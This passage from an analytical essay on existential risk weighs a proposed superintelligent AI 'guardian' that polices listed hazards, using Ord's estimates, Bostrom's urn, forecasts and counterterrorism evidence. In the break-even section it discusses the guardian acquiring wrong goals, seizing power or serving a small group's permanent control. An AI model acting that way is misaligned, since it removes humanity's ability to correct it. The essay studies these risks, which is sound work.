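The guardian would also need to know when to act. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions AI makes, and how much popular culture humans produce. These measures don't distinguish between what people have lost and what they have willingly given up. Someone would have to decide which values deserve protection, and a mistake in that decision could become permanent. The commenter who raised gradual disempowerment under the night watchman saw a similar difficulty with AI propaganda, because it is hard to say where legitimate influence ends.

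A guardian with a more modest mandate could leave these decisions to people and enforce any agreements that states reached about AI and automation. It would monitor everyone impartially, so a country could accept limits without fearing that its rivals were cheating. Another reader of the night-watchman essay doubted how much this would add, since states can already make strong commitments and the harder problem is knowing what to commit to. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so it would be hard to say what such an agreement should contain.

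## Technologies nobody has foreseen

People can describe competitive value erosion, but a list can't name a technology that nobody has thought of. Broad wording might still happen to cover it. Checking Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for this source of risk requires indirect evidence, such as humanity's record with past inventions, forecasts that leave room for surprise, and how accurate older lists of dangers have proved.

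### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

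Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only glass, metal and a battery. Hundreds of people around the world might each have destroyed a city, and no government could have removed the materials from circulation.

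The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't give a probability for the next hundred years. He calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Its phrase "at some point" could mean next year or a thousand years from now. Its threshold for devastation is also well below existential catastrophe: the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. So someone could be certain of the hypothesis and still reject Ord's estimate of 1 in 30.

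Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

- It lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, as easy nuclear bombs would.
- It gives powerful states a strong reason to attack, for instance because whoever strikes first can safely destroy the other side's weapons.
- It tempts a great many people to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, like a much worse version of global warming.
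- It causes a disaster by accident, even though responsible people judged it safe.

A guardian could act against dangerous weapons once somebody had added them to its list. But if millions of people each did slight damage, it would have no single culprit to stop, and a fatal accident might leave no time to change the list. Bostrom illustrates the danger of accidents with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, and 8 at most, but the bomb produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute. Physicists had earlier calculated that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, and fortunately they were right.

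### Estimating the risk from past inventions

One way to get a number is to treat the urn as a statistics problem. *A toy model for technological existential risk* uses Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. It assumes that, before anyone draws a ball, every possible proportion of black balls is equally likely. If *n* draws have produced no black ball, then

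chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a draw. The essay tries four answers, taking a black ball to mean extinction:

| One draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year in the last 250 years | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
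| A billion dollars of world output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

The essay warns against taking the model too literally. A commenter pointed out that the rule implies any event will eventually happen, and preferred to allow some chance that the urn has no black balls.

Suppose someone initially gives a 50% chance that the urn contains no black balls, and otherwise accepts the assumptions in the table's second row. A record of 250 safe draws is 251 times as likely from such an urn as it is under Laplace's assumption. The chance that any black balls exist therefore falls to 0.4%, and the risk for the next century falls from 28% to about 0.1%.

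The true risk could also be higher than a history without existential catastrophe suggests, because only people whose civilisation has survived can look back on it. So the history of invention is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk, including Ord's.

### Forecasts that leave room for surprise

In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of various causes would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They gave war 23%, natural pandemics 22% and "the unexpected" 21%. AI came next at 10%, and biological weapons were at 2.2%. The unexpected ranked this high even though the forecasters had tried hard to think of everything, including an alien invasion and the end of a simulated universe.

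Only four of the seven gave a number for the unexpected, and their numbers ranged from 15% to 30%. The category also included everything without a row of its own, such as famine, ecosystem collapse and nuclear war, which the group wanted to forecast separately but didn't. Some of the 21% therefore comes from well-known dangers.

The threshold is also far too low to measure existential risk. A million deaths is about 1 person in 8,000, and Covid killed at least that many.

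Tamay (2021), in *Ragnarök Question Series*, asked users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, about global catastrophes instead. The question, which opened in December 2021, was whether "other risks" would be the cause if one occurred. The forecast stood at 20.6% in both December 2024 and October 2025. Only 33 people had taken part, compared with several hundred for the question about AI.

Users gave AI 30%, nuclear war 26%, climate change and geoengineering 10%, and natural pandemics 9%, though not all at the same time. With the 20.6% for other risks, these add up to about 96%. That leaves only about 4% for engineered pathogens and nanotechnology together, which seems too little. Different people answered each question, so the answers need not add up to 100%.

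*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* gives another set of figures from the same site, dated September 2023 and weighted towards users with better records. These put the chance of a catastrophe from other risks by 2100 at 1.52%, about 12% of the sum for all causes. The chance of near-extinction from other risks, meaning the death of at least 95% of people within 25 years, was 0.13%, about 4% of the sum. Nuclear war and biotechnology together also came to 0.13%, so by these estimates the unnamed dangers pose as much risk of near-extinction as the short list.

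A reader of those estimates warned that some users may deliberately enter very low probabilities of extinction, because nobody would be left to deduct points if they were wrong. Another reader replied that they would almost certainly be dead by 2100 anyway, so the points would hardly matter to them.

The sources leave very different amounts of room for surprise:

| Source | What counts | Share for unnamed or unforeseen causes |
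|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | Death of at least 10% of people | 21% |
| Metaculus, weighted by record, September 2023 | Death of at least 10% of people | 12% |
| Metaculus, weighted by record, September 2023 | Death of at least 95% of people | 4% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 18% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | Up to about half |

Only Ord's row measures existential risk, and only his is limited to unforeseen dangers. The "other" category on Metaculus presumably includes asteroids and supervolcanoes, which have no question of their own in the series. The superforecasters' share may come largely from adding medians.

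### How well earlier lists would have done

One Samotsvety forecaster suggested working out how many past catastrophes would have come as a complete surprise. Lists of dangerous technologies can be tested in a similar way. The table below gives a list that an informed person might have written in each of four years, and the share of the summed risk in Ord's table that each list covers. The last two columns add one danger that some people already took seriously at the time.

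| Year | Likely list | Share of Ord's risk | Possible addition | Share with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Poison gas, bombing from the air | 0% | Germ warfare | 18% |
| 1960 | Nuclear war | 0.5% | Biological weapons | 18% |
| 1990 | Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1.6% | Engineered pathogens | 19% |
| 2015 | The 1990 list and engineered pathogens | 19% | Misaligned AI | 72% |

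Hardly anyone in 1930 would have put nuclear weapons on a list of dangerous technologies. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, still dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The EA Forum's *Unknown existential risk* notes that the first atomic bombs came just over a decade after Szilard's idea. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the wartime chief of staff of the American armed forces, said the bomb would never go off, even though he was close to the project, had taught physics and chemistry, and knew the navy's weapons well. Nielsen attributes this mistake to how absurd a bomb made by bringing together two inert lumps of material seems to anyone who doesn't know the physics.

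By 1960 nuclear war was the obvious danger. Even the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote about the dangers of technology in general in 1955, had specific worries that were mostly about nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate. Crediting him with foreseeing all the risk in Ord's climate row would raise the 1960 score only to about 1%.

The additions show how much a list's score depends on its wording. A 1925 treaty banned germ warfare, so an informed person could have included it in a 1930 list. If the entry had covered only natural diseases such as plague and anthrax, the list would have missed nearly everything that worries people about engineered pandemics today. If the entry had read "any disease that people spread or create", the list would have scored better than a 1990 list that left biology out.

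These scores are limited evidence, partly because they depend on Ord's judgement that nuclear war poses little existential risk. On the tournament superforecasters' figures, a list containing only nuclear war would cover about 7% of extinction risk and 44% of the risk of a global catastrophe.

The test also measures old lists against the dangers of the century after 2020. In 1960 nobody could engineer a pandemic or build a superintelligence, so a list of only nuclear war may have covered much of the existential risk from technology over the next couple of decades. That list looks bad now because it is old, which is more a reason to revise lists than to distrust them.

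The high score for 2015 doesn't prove that foresight has improved either, because Ord published his table only five years later and drew on many of the same worries. Still, far more people now study such dangers for a living than in 1960, when the subject barely existed, so today's list may well last longer. Hindsight also makes the additions look easier to foresee than they were. A 1960 list of every danger that any serious person had mentioned would have included more of Ord's risks, but also many that came to nothing.

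### Mirror life and the wording of a list

Mirror life is a recent example of a danger that hardly anyone had on a list. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants, because those defences mostly recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade.

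Whether a guardian with an older mandate could have prevented one depends on how its makers had described the biological danger:

| Wording | Would it cover mirror bacteria? |
|---|---|
| Smallpox, influenza and other named pathogens | No |
| Self-replicating weapons | Only if someone built them as weapons |
| Engineered pandemics | Yes, if they spread disease among people |
| Any artificial organism that could spread out of control | Yes |

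Nobody had mirror life in mind when choosing the short list's wording, but it would cover the most direct danger, which is mirror bacteria infecting many people. It might not cover bacteria that destroyed crops or forests without infecting many people. The broadest wording would cover that case too.

Bostrom's urn helps to explain why broad wording works. In his original picture, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He then suggests a more realistic version in which a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour. "Can copy itself" is one such texture. A guardian that watched everything with that property would catch some black balls before anyone knew their colour. But it would also have authority over a lot of harmless research, and broad wording in biology wouldn't help with a new kind of bomb.

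Guarding against unforeseen technologies would ultimately require a mandate to stop any technology that could devastate civilisation. Bostrom thinks targeted measures, such as stricter checks on biology laboratories, protect against only some scenarios and perhaps only for a time. General protection would require states to be able to intercept almost anyone who prepared an act of mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones while AI checks the recordings. If this cost $140 a person each year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world income. He doesn't claim that people should accept such a system, which could also keep a dictatorship in power.

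### Whether the unforeseen share is padding

A sceptic could say that Ord's 1 in 30 is padding added to look modest, with no mechanism behind it and no past cases to count. The Metaculus forecasters with good records attributed only a small part of near-extinction risk to other risks. The EA Forum entry, which takes unknown risks seriously, accepts that most ideas people laugh off today will probably remain laughable.

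People also tend to have some warning of dangerous technologies. The first atomic bomb came 12 years after Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986. A technology that nobody can foresee in 2026 might be familiar long before it could destroy humanity's future, which would leave time to add it to the list.

Bostrom doubts that the warning would always be long enough. A laboratory might publish a result, and the next week a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill millions. International agreements can take decades, so governments might not be able to add the danger to a guardian's list in time.

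*What percentage of things that could kill us all are “Other” risks?* argues for leaving a lot of room for risks nobody has foreseen and suggests collecting extinction scenarios from fiction to stretch people's imaginations, though its author wonders whether he overestimates human ignorance. Nielsen thinks people will probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that let a small group cause a catastrophe. He admits this is partly intuition. In his experience, physicists and chemists have a stronger sense than economists of how much power may lie hidden in matter, and he suspects this is why many economists find existential risk unconvincing.

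Anyone who removes the padding changes the extended list's result much more than the short list's. These figures vary only the unforeseen row in Ord's table and treat the hazards as independent:

| Existential risk from unforeseen technologies | Short list removes | Extended list removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 85% |
| 3.3% (Ord) | 16% | 69% |
| 10% | 12% | 49% |
| 25% | 6% | 26% |

Even if unforeseen technologies posed no risk, policing the short list would remove only a fifth of existential risk, because misaligned AI would still make up most of the total. Tripling Ord's estimate of the risk from unforeseen technologies would lower the share removed by policing the extended list from about two-thirds to about half.

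### Whether advanced AI would foresee more

A superintelligent guardian might recognise dangers no human had imagined. Under a limited mandate, it wouldn't be allowed to act against them, but it could still warn people and propose additions to its list. That could make the share of risk from unforeseen dangers much smaller than estimated by Ord, who didn't assume there would be such an adviser.

Nielsen expects that superintelligence would also speed up science greatly, and so hasten the discovery of recipes for ruin. He accepts that experiments and observations take time, but thinks AI would remove many of today's bottlenecks. Making AI obey its users perfectly wouldn't solve the problem, because some users might want a weapon. If other companies had systems nearly as capable as the guardian, people might make a century's worth of discoveries in a few years, and the guardian would have to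 identify each danger before its rivals' users could exploit it.

A warning could be dangerous too. In Bostrom's story of easy nuclear bombs, Szilard can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret. The guardian would face the same problem whenever it asked governments to add something to its list. It could ask them to ban a broad category of technologies without saying why, but they would have to extend its powers on trust.

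## Incomplete enforcement, substitution and the guardian's own failure

The shares of 16% and 69% from Ord's table rest on four assumptions: the guardian never misses a listed hazard, the people it stops never try anything else, the unlisted risks stay the same, and the guardian itself never goes wrong. Dropping these assumptions one at a time shows how much each matters.

### Partial enforcement

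Suppose the guardian prevents only a fraction *e* of the existential risk from each listed hazard. Each listed probability p becomes (1 − e)p, the unlisted ones stay the same, and the calculation multiplies the chances of survival as before. If e is 80%, the risk from engineered pandemics falls from 3.33% to 0.67%, and that from nuclear war falls from 0.1% to 0.02%. Total existential risk falls from 17.8% to 15.5%, so policing the short list removes about 13% of it.

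| Fraction of listed risk prevented | Short list removes | Extended list removes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% | 69% |
| 90% | 15% | 62% |
| 80% | 13% | 55% |
| 50% | 8% | 34% |

As e falls, the share of risk removed falls almost proportionally. A guardian that stopped only half the risk on the extended list would still remove twice as much risk as one that enforced the short list perfectly.

Airport security gives some idea of what ordinary enforcement can achieve. American airports introduced metal detectors and baggage inspection in early 1973, and 11 hijackings took place between then and 1976. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, report William Landes's estimate that there would have been 41 to 67 more without the screening and the increased chance of arrest. That implies the measures prevented about 79% to 86% of the hijackings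 that would otherwise have happened. A superintelligent guardian should be better at enforcement than airport screening, but a pathogen is much easier to hide than a gun.

Existing controls on biology could be much stronger. Wiblin and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, had four employees. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a high-security British laboratory through a badly maintained pipe. The laboratory made repairs and got its licence back, and two weeks later the virus leaked again.

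A written ban seems to do little by itself. Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990) found in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* that international agreements had no discernible effect on terrorism, and pointed out that governments have incentives to break them. If the same is true of agreements on pathogens and warheads, most of a guardian's value would come from enforcing the list.

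The fraction e measures how much risk the guardian prevents, which may be much less than the fraction of attackers it stops. In a study of 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003, Dugan and colleagues found that metal detectors and police at checkpoints made new attempts less likely overall. But when they separated hijackers by motive, they found a significant reduction only in attempts by people who weren't terrorists.

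An attack that could end humanity would probably come from unusually capable and determined people. Suppose amateurs make up 90% of attackers but account for 10% of the existential risk, and experts account for the rest. A guardian that stopped every amateur and half of the experts would stop 95% of attackers but remove only 55% of the risk.

Enforcement may also work better against some hazards than others. On Ord's figures, a guardian that prevented 99% of the risk from nuclear war but only half of the risk from engineered pandemics would remove 8% of total risk. If those rates were swapped, it would remove 16%. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that scientists understand biological risks fairly well, so most of the remaining obstacles are in engineering and policy, whereas nobody knows precisely how an AI catastrophe would unfold. If the guardian prevented 80% of the risk on the short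 list but only half of the risk from misaligned AI, policing the extended list would remove 39% of total risk.

Replacing p with (1 − e)p works here because the listed risks are small. The approximation would fail if hundreds of people could make Bostrom's easy nuclear bombs. If 100 groups a century had the means to end civilisation and tried to, a guardian that stopped each with 99% reliability would still have a 63% chance of letting at least one through.

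### Substitution after airport screening

People who can't use one weapon may turn to another. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such substitution in quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. They modelled the different kinds of attack together and estimated how the number of each changed after governments introduced a new policy, to see whether one kind rose as another fell.

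After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges became more common. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found a one-for-one shift from hijackings to other attacks that need complex planning, such as kidnappings. The number of attacks can also be a poor measure of harm. The US National Science Foundation reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists bypassed protected buildings and attacked people instead, there may have been fewer incidents but the harm to people was greater.

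Later research makes substitution look less inevitable. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, followed terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were installed. They found a mixture of displacement, in which other attacks increased, and diffusion of benefits, in which security measures also reduced attacks they weren't designed to stop. Enders and Sandler had themselves found that the detectors reduced incidents involving diplomats. Dugan and colleagues found that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successful ones, so stopping early attempts might also prevent imitations.

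The evidence is thin. For *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies* (2006), Lum, Kennedy and Sherley located more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found only seven that evaluated a policy with even moderately rigorous methods. They concluded that metal detectors reduce hijackings, but that terrorists may switch to other kinds of attack.

If substitution brings back a fraction *s* of the prevented risk through hazards that aren't on the list, the guardian removes only *e* × (1 − *s*) of the listed risk. With *e* at 80%, the short list's share falls from 13% to 10% if *s* is 25%, and to about 7% if *s* is 50%.

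But s can be small even if every attacker switches, because it also depends on how dangerous their second choice is. If they all turned to a weapon that was 1% as likely as their first choice to destroy humanity's potential, s would be 1%. So even if kidnappings replace hijackings one for one, it doesn't follow that existential risks replace each other at the same rate.

### How far the airport evidence carries over

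A group that wants to kill everyone has far fewer kinds of attack to choose from than one that wants publicity or the release of prisoners, and the short list already includes two of the most obvious. Nobody chooses accidents or false alarms, so preventing them doesn't lead anyone to try another method. However, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that little of his estimate for engineered pandemics comes from accidents in research that makes natural diseases more dangerous. He rates the risk so highly because armies or murderous cults might deliberately design something far worse, and those groups could look for other means if pathogens were policed.

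States have more money than terrorists and can wait longer. They also usually want to deter or defeat a rival, so they might accept any weapon with a similar military effect. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, warn that competition between technological powers could weaken safety precautions and encourage investment in autonomous weapons. States might build more military AI once their warheads were useless. If that raised the existential risk from AI from 10% to about 13%, it would cancel the short list's whole benefit.

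A ban can even make a weapon more attractive. Wiblin and colleagues recount that a treaty against biological weapons directly inspired Japan's programme to build them in the Second World War, on the reasoning that weapons Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially good to have. A guardian could stop a programme like that, but every government could also learn from a published list which weapons the guardian would ignore.

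The amount of substitution would depend on what the guardian did to the people it caught. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks more costly or less likely to succeed, from offensive ones, such as capturing or killing terrorists. A metal detector is defensive, and so is a guardian that destroys a pathogen but leaves its makers free to plan something else. Detaining the makers would reduce substitution, but a limited mandate might not allow the guardian to hold people whose next plan involved no listed weapon.

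### Nuclear war as a risk factor

Preventing a listed hazard can also change the risk from unlisted ones, if the listed hazard is a risk factor for them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also count as a risk factor anything that weakens people's ability to respond. Their example is great-power war, which might lead countries to use weapons of mass destruction or spend more on inventing new ones.

Ord estimates that total existential risk would fall by a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, without great-power war. Public health researchers make similar estimates when they ask how much disease would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord roughly guesses that climate change contributes between 0.1 and 1 points, mainly by straining governments and their relations with each other. He warns that almost anything good for society might count as reducing a risk factor, so the idea of risk factors could draw people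 away from more focused work.

Nuclear war may be a risk factor too. *A critique of The Precipice* considers a nuclear exchange that doesn't end humanity's future but leaves people more vulnerable to other dangers. Preventing such an exchange would then also reduce the risk from AI and unforeseen technologies. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* mentions AI that destabilises nuclear strategy as another possible source of existential risk. Preventing nuclear war would remove much of that danger.

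On the other hand, great powers that no longer feared nuclear retaliation might fight more conventional wars, which would raise the unlisted risks. People still disagree about how much nuclear deterrence has contributed to peace, but we can calculate how much the result depends on the answer. The next table assumes that the guardian enforces the short list perfectly and that its presence changes all the unlisted human-made risks by the same proportion.

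| Change in unlisted human-made risks | Short list removes |
|---|---|
| Down 10% | 24% |
| Down 5% | 20% |
| None | 16% |
| Up 5% | 12% |
| Up 10% | 8% |
| Up 21% | 0% |

Changes of this size are plausible. Ord suggested to Wiblin and colleagues that the strain from climate change alone might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by about a tenth, though he was only illustrating how such an effect could work.

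Ord's estimate for great-power war suggests that weaker deterrence would probably do limited harm. If the possibility of such a war now contributes 1.7 points of existential risk, doubling its likelihood would add another 1.7 points, which is less than the 2.9 points that policing the short list removes. The likelihood would have to rise to about 2.75 times its present level to cancel the benefit, which is impossible if it is already above 36%. Some of the 1.7 points presumably comes from weapons the guardian would block, so the real harm could be smaller. It could also be larger if future wars are more dangerous than the ones Ord had in mind.

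### The break-even point

The guardian could cause an existential catastrophe itself. It might have the wrong goals from the start, acquire them later, or obey a small group that used it to take permanent control. If the guardian seized power, people might never be able to correct the mistake. If it merely stopped working, the old risks would return, perhaps in a world that had let its other defences lapse.

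Let *g* be the chance that the guardian destroys humanity's potential during the century, *L* the combined risk from the listed hazards, and *U* the chance of escaping all the unlisted ones. If everything is independent and the guardian enforces its list perfectly, then:

survival without the guardian = U × (1 − L)

survival with the guardian = U × (1 − g)

U appears on both lines and cancels out, so the guardian makes humanity safer only if g is smaller than L. On Ord's figures, the break-even points are:

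short list: L = 1 − (0.9667 × 0.999) = 3.4%

extended list: L = 1 − (0.9 × 0.9667 × 0.999) = 13.1%

This test doesn't require an estimate of the risk from unforeseen technologies or other unlisted hazards. Imperfect enforcement makes the test stricter. If the guardian prevents only 80% of the listed risk, its own chance of causing a catastrophe must be below 2.8% with the short list and 10.7% with the extended list.

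These are demanding standards. Ord gives a 20% chance that humanity would lose control of its future if it built an AI more intelligent than humans. If a guardian were that dangerous, building it would raise total existential risk from 17.8% to about 32% if it policed the short list, or 24% if it policed the extended list.

The 20% figure may be wrong for a guardian, because its makers might be much more careful than the average developer and might be replacing a project that would have gone ahead anyway. If somebody is certain to build superintelligence this century, Ord's figures imply a 20% risk from AI even without a guardian, and the extended list's break-even point rises to about 23%. A guardian with a 20% chance of failure would then just pass the test. The short list's break-even point would stay at 3.4%. However, g should count only the danger the guardian adds, which could be small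 if it replaced an equally risky project.

The 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction risk give lower break-even points:

| Source | Short list | Extended list | Risk from AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 3.4% | 13.1% | 10% |
| Tournament experts | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.08% | 0.46% | 0.38% |

On all three sets of estimates, AI is more dangerous than the short list's two hazards combined. Anyone who thinks a guardian would add as much risk as all other AI should therefore reject one that polices only the short list. The same reasoning can't rule out a guardian that polices the extended list, because that list includes the risk from AI. But the tournament's figures cover only extinction, so they leave out the risk that a guardian keeps everyone alive under permanent control.

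Even a small chance that the guardian itself causes a catastrophe can cancel most of the benefit left after incomplete enforcement and substitution. Suppose the guardian prevents 80% of the listed risk and a quarter of the prevented risk returns by other means. If the guardian has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, policing the short list would remove 5% of total risk and policing the extended list would remove 36%. With a 2% chance, those figures would fall to 0.4% and 31%.

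### Whether a wider mandate makes failure more likely

To police misaligned AI, the guardian would have to watch the companies that build it, overrule governments that support them and judge which systems are dangerous. Each duty gives it more chances to make a serious mistake. It might also block the only AI systems that could stop it if it went wrong.

The additional danger worth accepting from an extended-list guardian is roughly equal to the risk from misaligned AI. If a short-list guardian had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, then on Ord's figures and with perfect enforcement, an extended-list guardian would be the better choice as long as its own chance was below 11.8%. With Fodor's estimate of 0.05% for AI, that limit would fall to about 2.05%, so almost any additional danger would be too much.

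However, a short list might not make the guardian much safer. A guardian able to stop every nuclear war and find every hidden laboratory would already have enough power to take over the world. If most of the danger comes from that power, leaving AI off the list gives up most of the benefit for a small gain in safety. The case for a short list is stronger if the main danger is that the guardian will misjudge what its mandate allows, because deciding whether an AI is misaligned takes far more judgement than recognising a missile launch.

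## What removing part of the risk is worth over many centuries

The shares calculated so far cover roughly one century, but most people who worry about existential risk care about a much longer future. How much a guardian adds to that future depends on how dangerous the later centuries are. Removing 16% of the risk for a hundred years could add less than a fifth of a century of civilisation, or almost 300 centuries.

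### Constant risk

The simplest model gives every century the same chance *r* of an existential catastrophe. Humanity then lasts 1 ÷ r centuries on average, counting the one in which the catastrophe happens. If a guardian removes a share *f* of the risk in every century, humanity lasts 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as long. With Ord's figures repeated forever, the results are:

| | No guardian | Short list | Extended list |
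|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per century | 17.8% | 14.9% | 5.5% |
| Average survival | 5.6 centuries | 6.7 centuries | 18.3 centuries |
| Chance of surviving 10 centuries | 14% | 20% | 57% |
| Chance of surviving 100 centuries | 1 in 340 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 280 |

Policing the short list would make humanity's future about 1.2 times as long on average, and policing the extended list would make it about 3.3 times as long. The benefit grows faster than the share of risk removed. A guardian that removed 90% of the risk would make the future 10 times as long, and one that removed 99% would make it 100 times as long. Even policing the extended list would leave too much risk for humanity to have much hope of lasting 10,000 years.

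### Thorstad's argument

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad uses a version of this model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value follows it. The expected value of the future is then:

value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

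The whole future is worth only four times as much as one century if the risk is 20% per century, but nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

In this model, cutting the current century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth f × v, whatever the risk was to begin with. Halving a 20% risk for one century raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v, and halving a 2% risk raises it from 49v to 49.5v. The gain is the same because halving the higher risk is more likely to save humanity, but leaves it with a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

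A guardian that policed the short list for one century would therefore be worth 0.16v, and one that policed the extended list would be worth 0.69v. Even a guardian that prevented every catastrophe for a century couldn't be worth more than v, because it wouldn't make the next century any safer.

A permanent guardian is worth more. Its value is f ÷ (1 − f) × v ÷ r, or 1.1v for the short list and 12.7v for the extended list. But a higher initial risk makes a permanent guardian less valuable. Removing 90% of the risk in every century is worth 45v if the risk starts at 20%, and 450v if it starts at 2%.

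Thorstad also considers the possibility that later centuries will be more valuable, as they might be if more people lived better lives. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, he supposes that the tenth century is worth 100 times as much as the present one, the hundredth 10,000 times as much, and so on. Removing a tenth of one century's risk is then worth 4.5v if the risk is 20% per century, but about 50,000v if it is 0.2%. He concludes that people who think existential risk is very high have less reason to think that reducing it is overwhelmingly important, unless they also expect the risk to fall.

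### The time of perils

The time of perils hypothesis, which takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Ord has a similar view. He told the interviewer Andy Fitch that the precipice is a narrow and uniquely dangerous stretch of humanity's journey, not a cliff people can back away from.

If the danger lasts *N* centuries, removing a fraction *f* of the first century's risk is worth:

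f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

V is the value of the future once humanity is safe. The first term is the benefit during the dangerous period, which is never more than v. The second term is the increase in humanity's chance of reaching safety, multiplied by V.

The next table applies the formula to a guardian that works perfectly for one century and then stops. It gives the guardian's value in centuries of civilisation at two levels of risk after the danger has passed.

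| Dangerous centuries, including this one | Short list, 1% later | Short list, 0.01% later | Extended list, 1% later | Extended list, 0.01% later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 292 | 12 | 1,237 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 240 | 10 | 1,016 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 133 | 6 | 564 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 50 | 2.7 | 211 |
| The danger never ends | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Choosing the extended list multiplies the value by about four in every row. Whether and when the danger ends can change the value by a factor of nearly 1,800.

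### Whether the danger will end

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall far enough or soon enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds them vague about how. If wisdom means countries acting together for everyone's benefit, he argues, it would make existential risk at most 20 times as important to the governments of the largest countries. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so uniting the world would give their governments at most 20 times as many people to protect. He thinks a safe future needs a far bigger change.

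Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that distance would protect people from misaligned AI or bioterrorism.

The argument Thorstad takes most seriously comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Risk could then rise before falling towards zero. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, while the greatest dangers come from new technology. Research on safety can itself be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. Governments may also spend too little on safety, because each would prefer the others to pay.

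Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, have since developed the argument for a world that already has risky technology. Stopping technological growth isn't safe in such a world, and they find that some growth typically lowers the total risk because it produces solutions sooner and makes people willing to pay for them. This is an argument against stopping all progress, but it doesn't show that risk will fall to 0.01% a century.

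### AI as the way out

Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, but he doesn't pursue the question. One reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper found this very unsatisfactory, because AI seemed to be the main reason most people believe the time of perils hypothesis. Another reader thought Thorstad was right to keep the paper to one subject, and called it wishful thinking to expect AI to reduce every other risk to almost zero forever.

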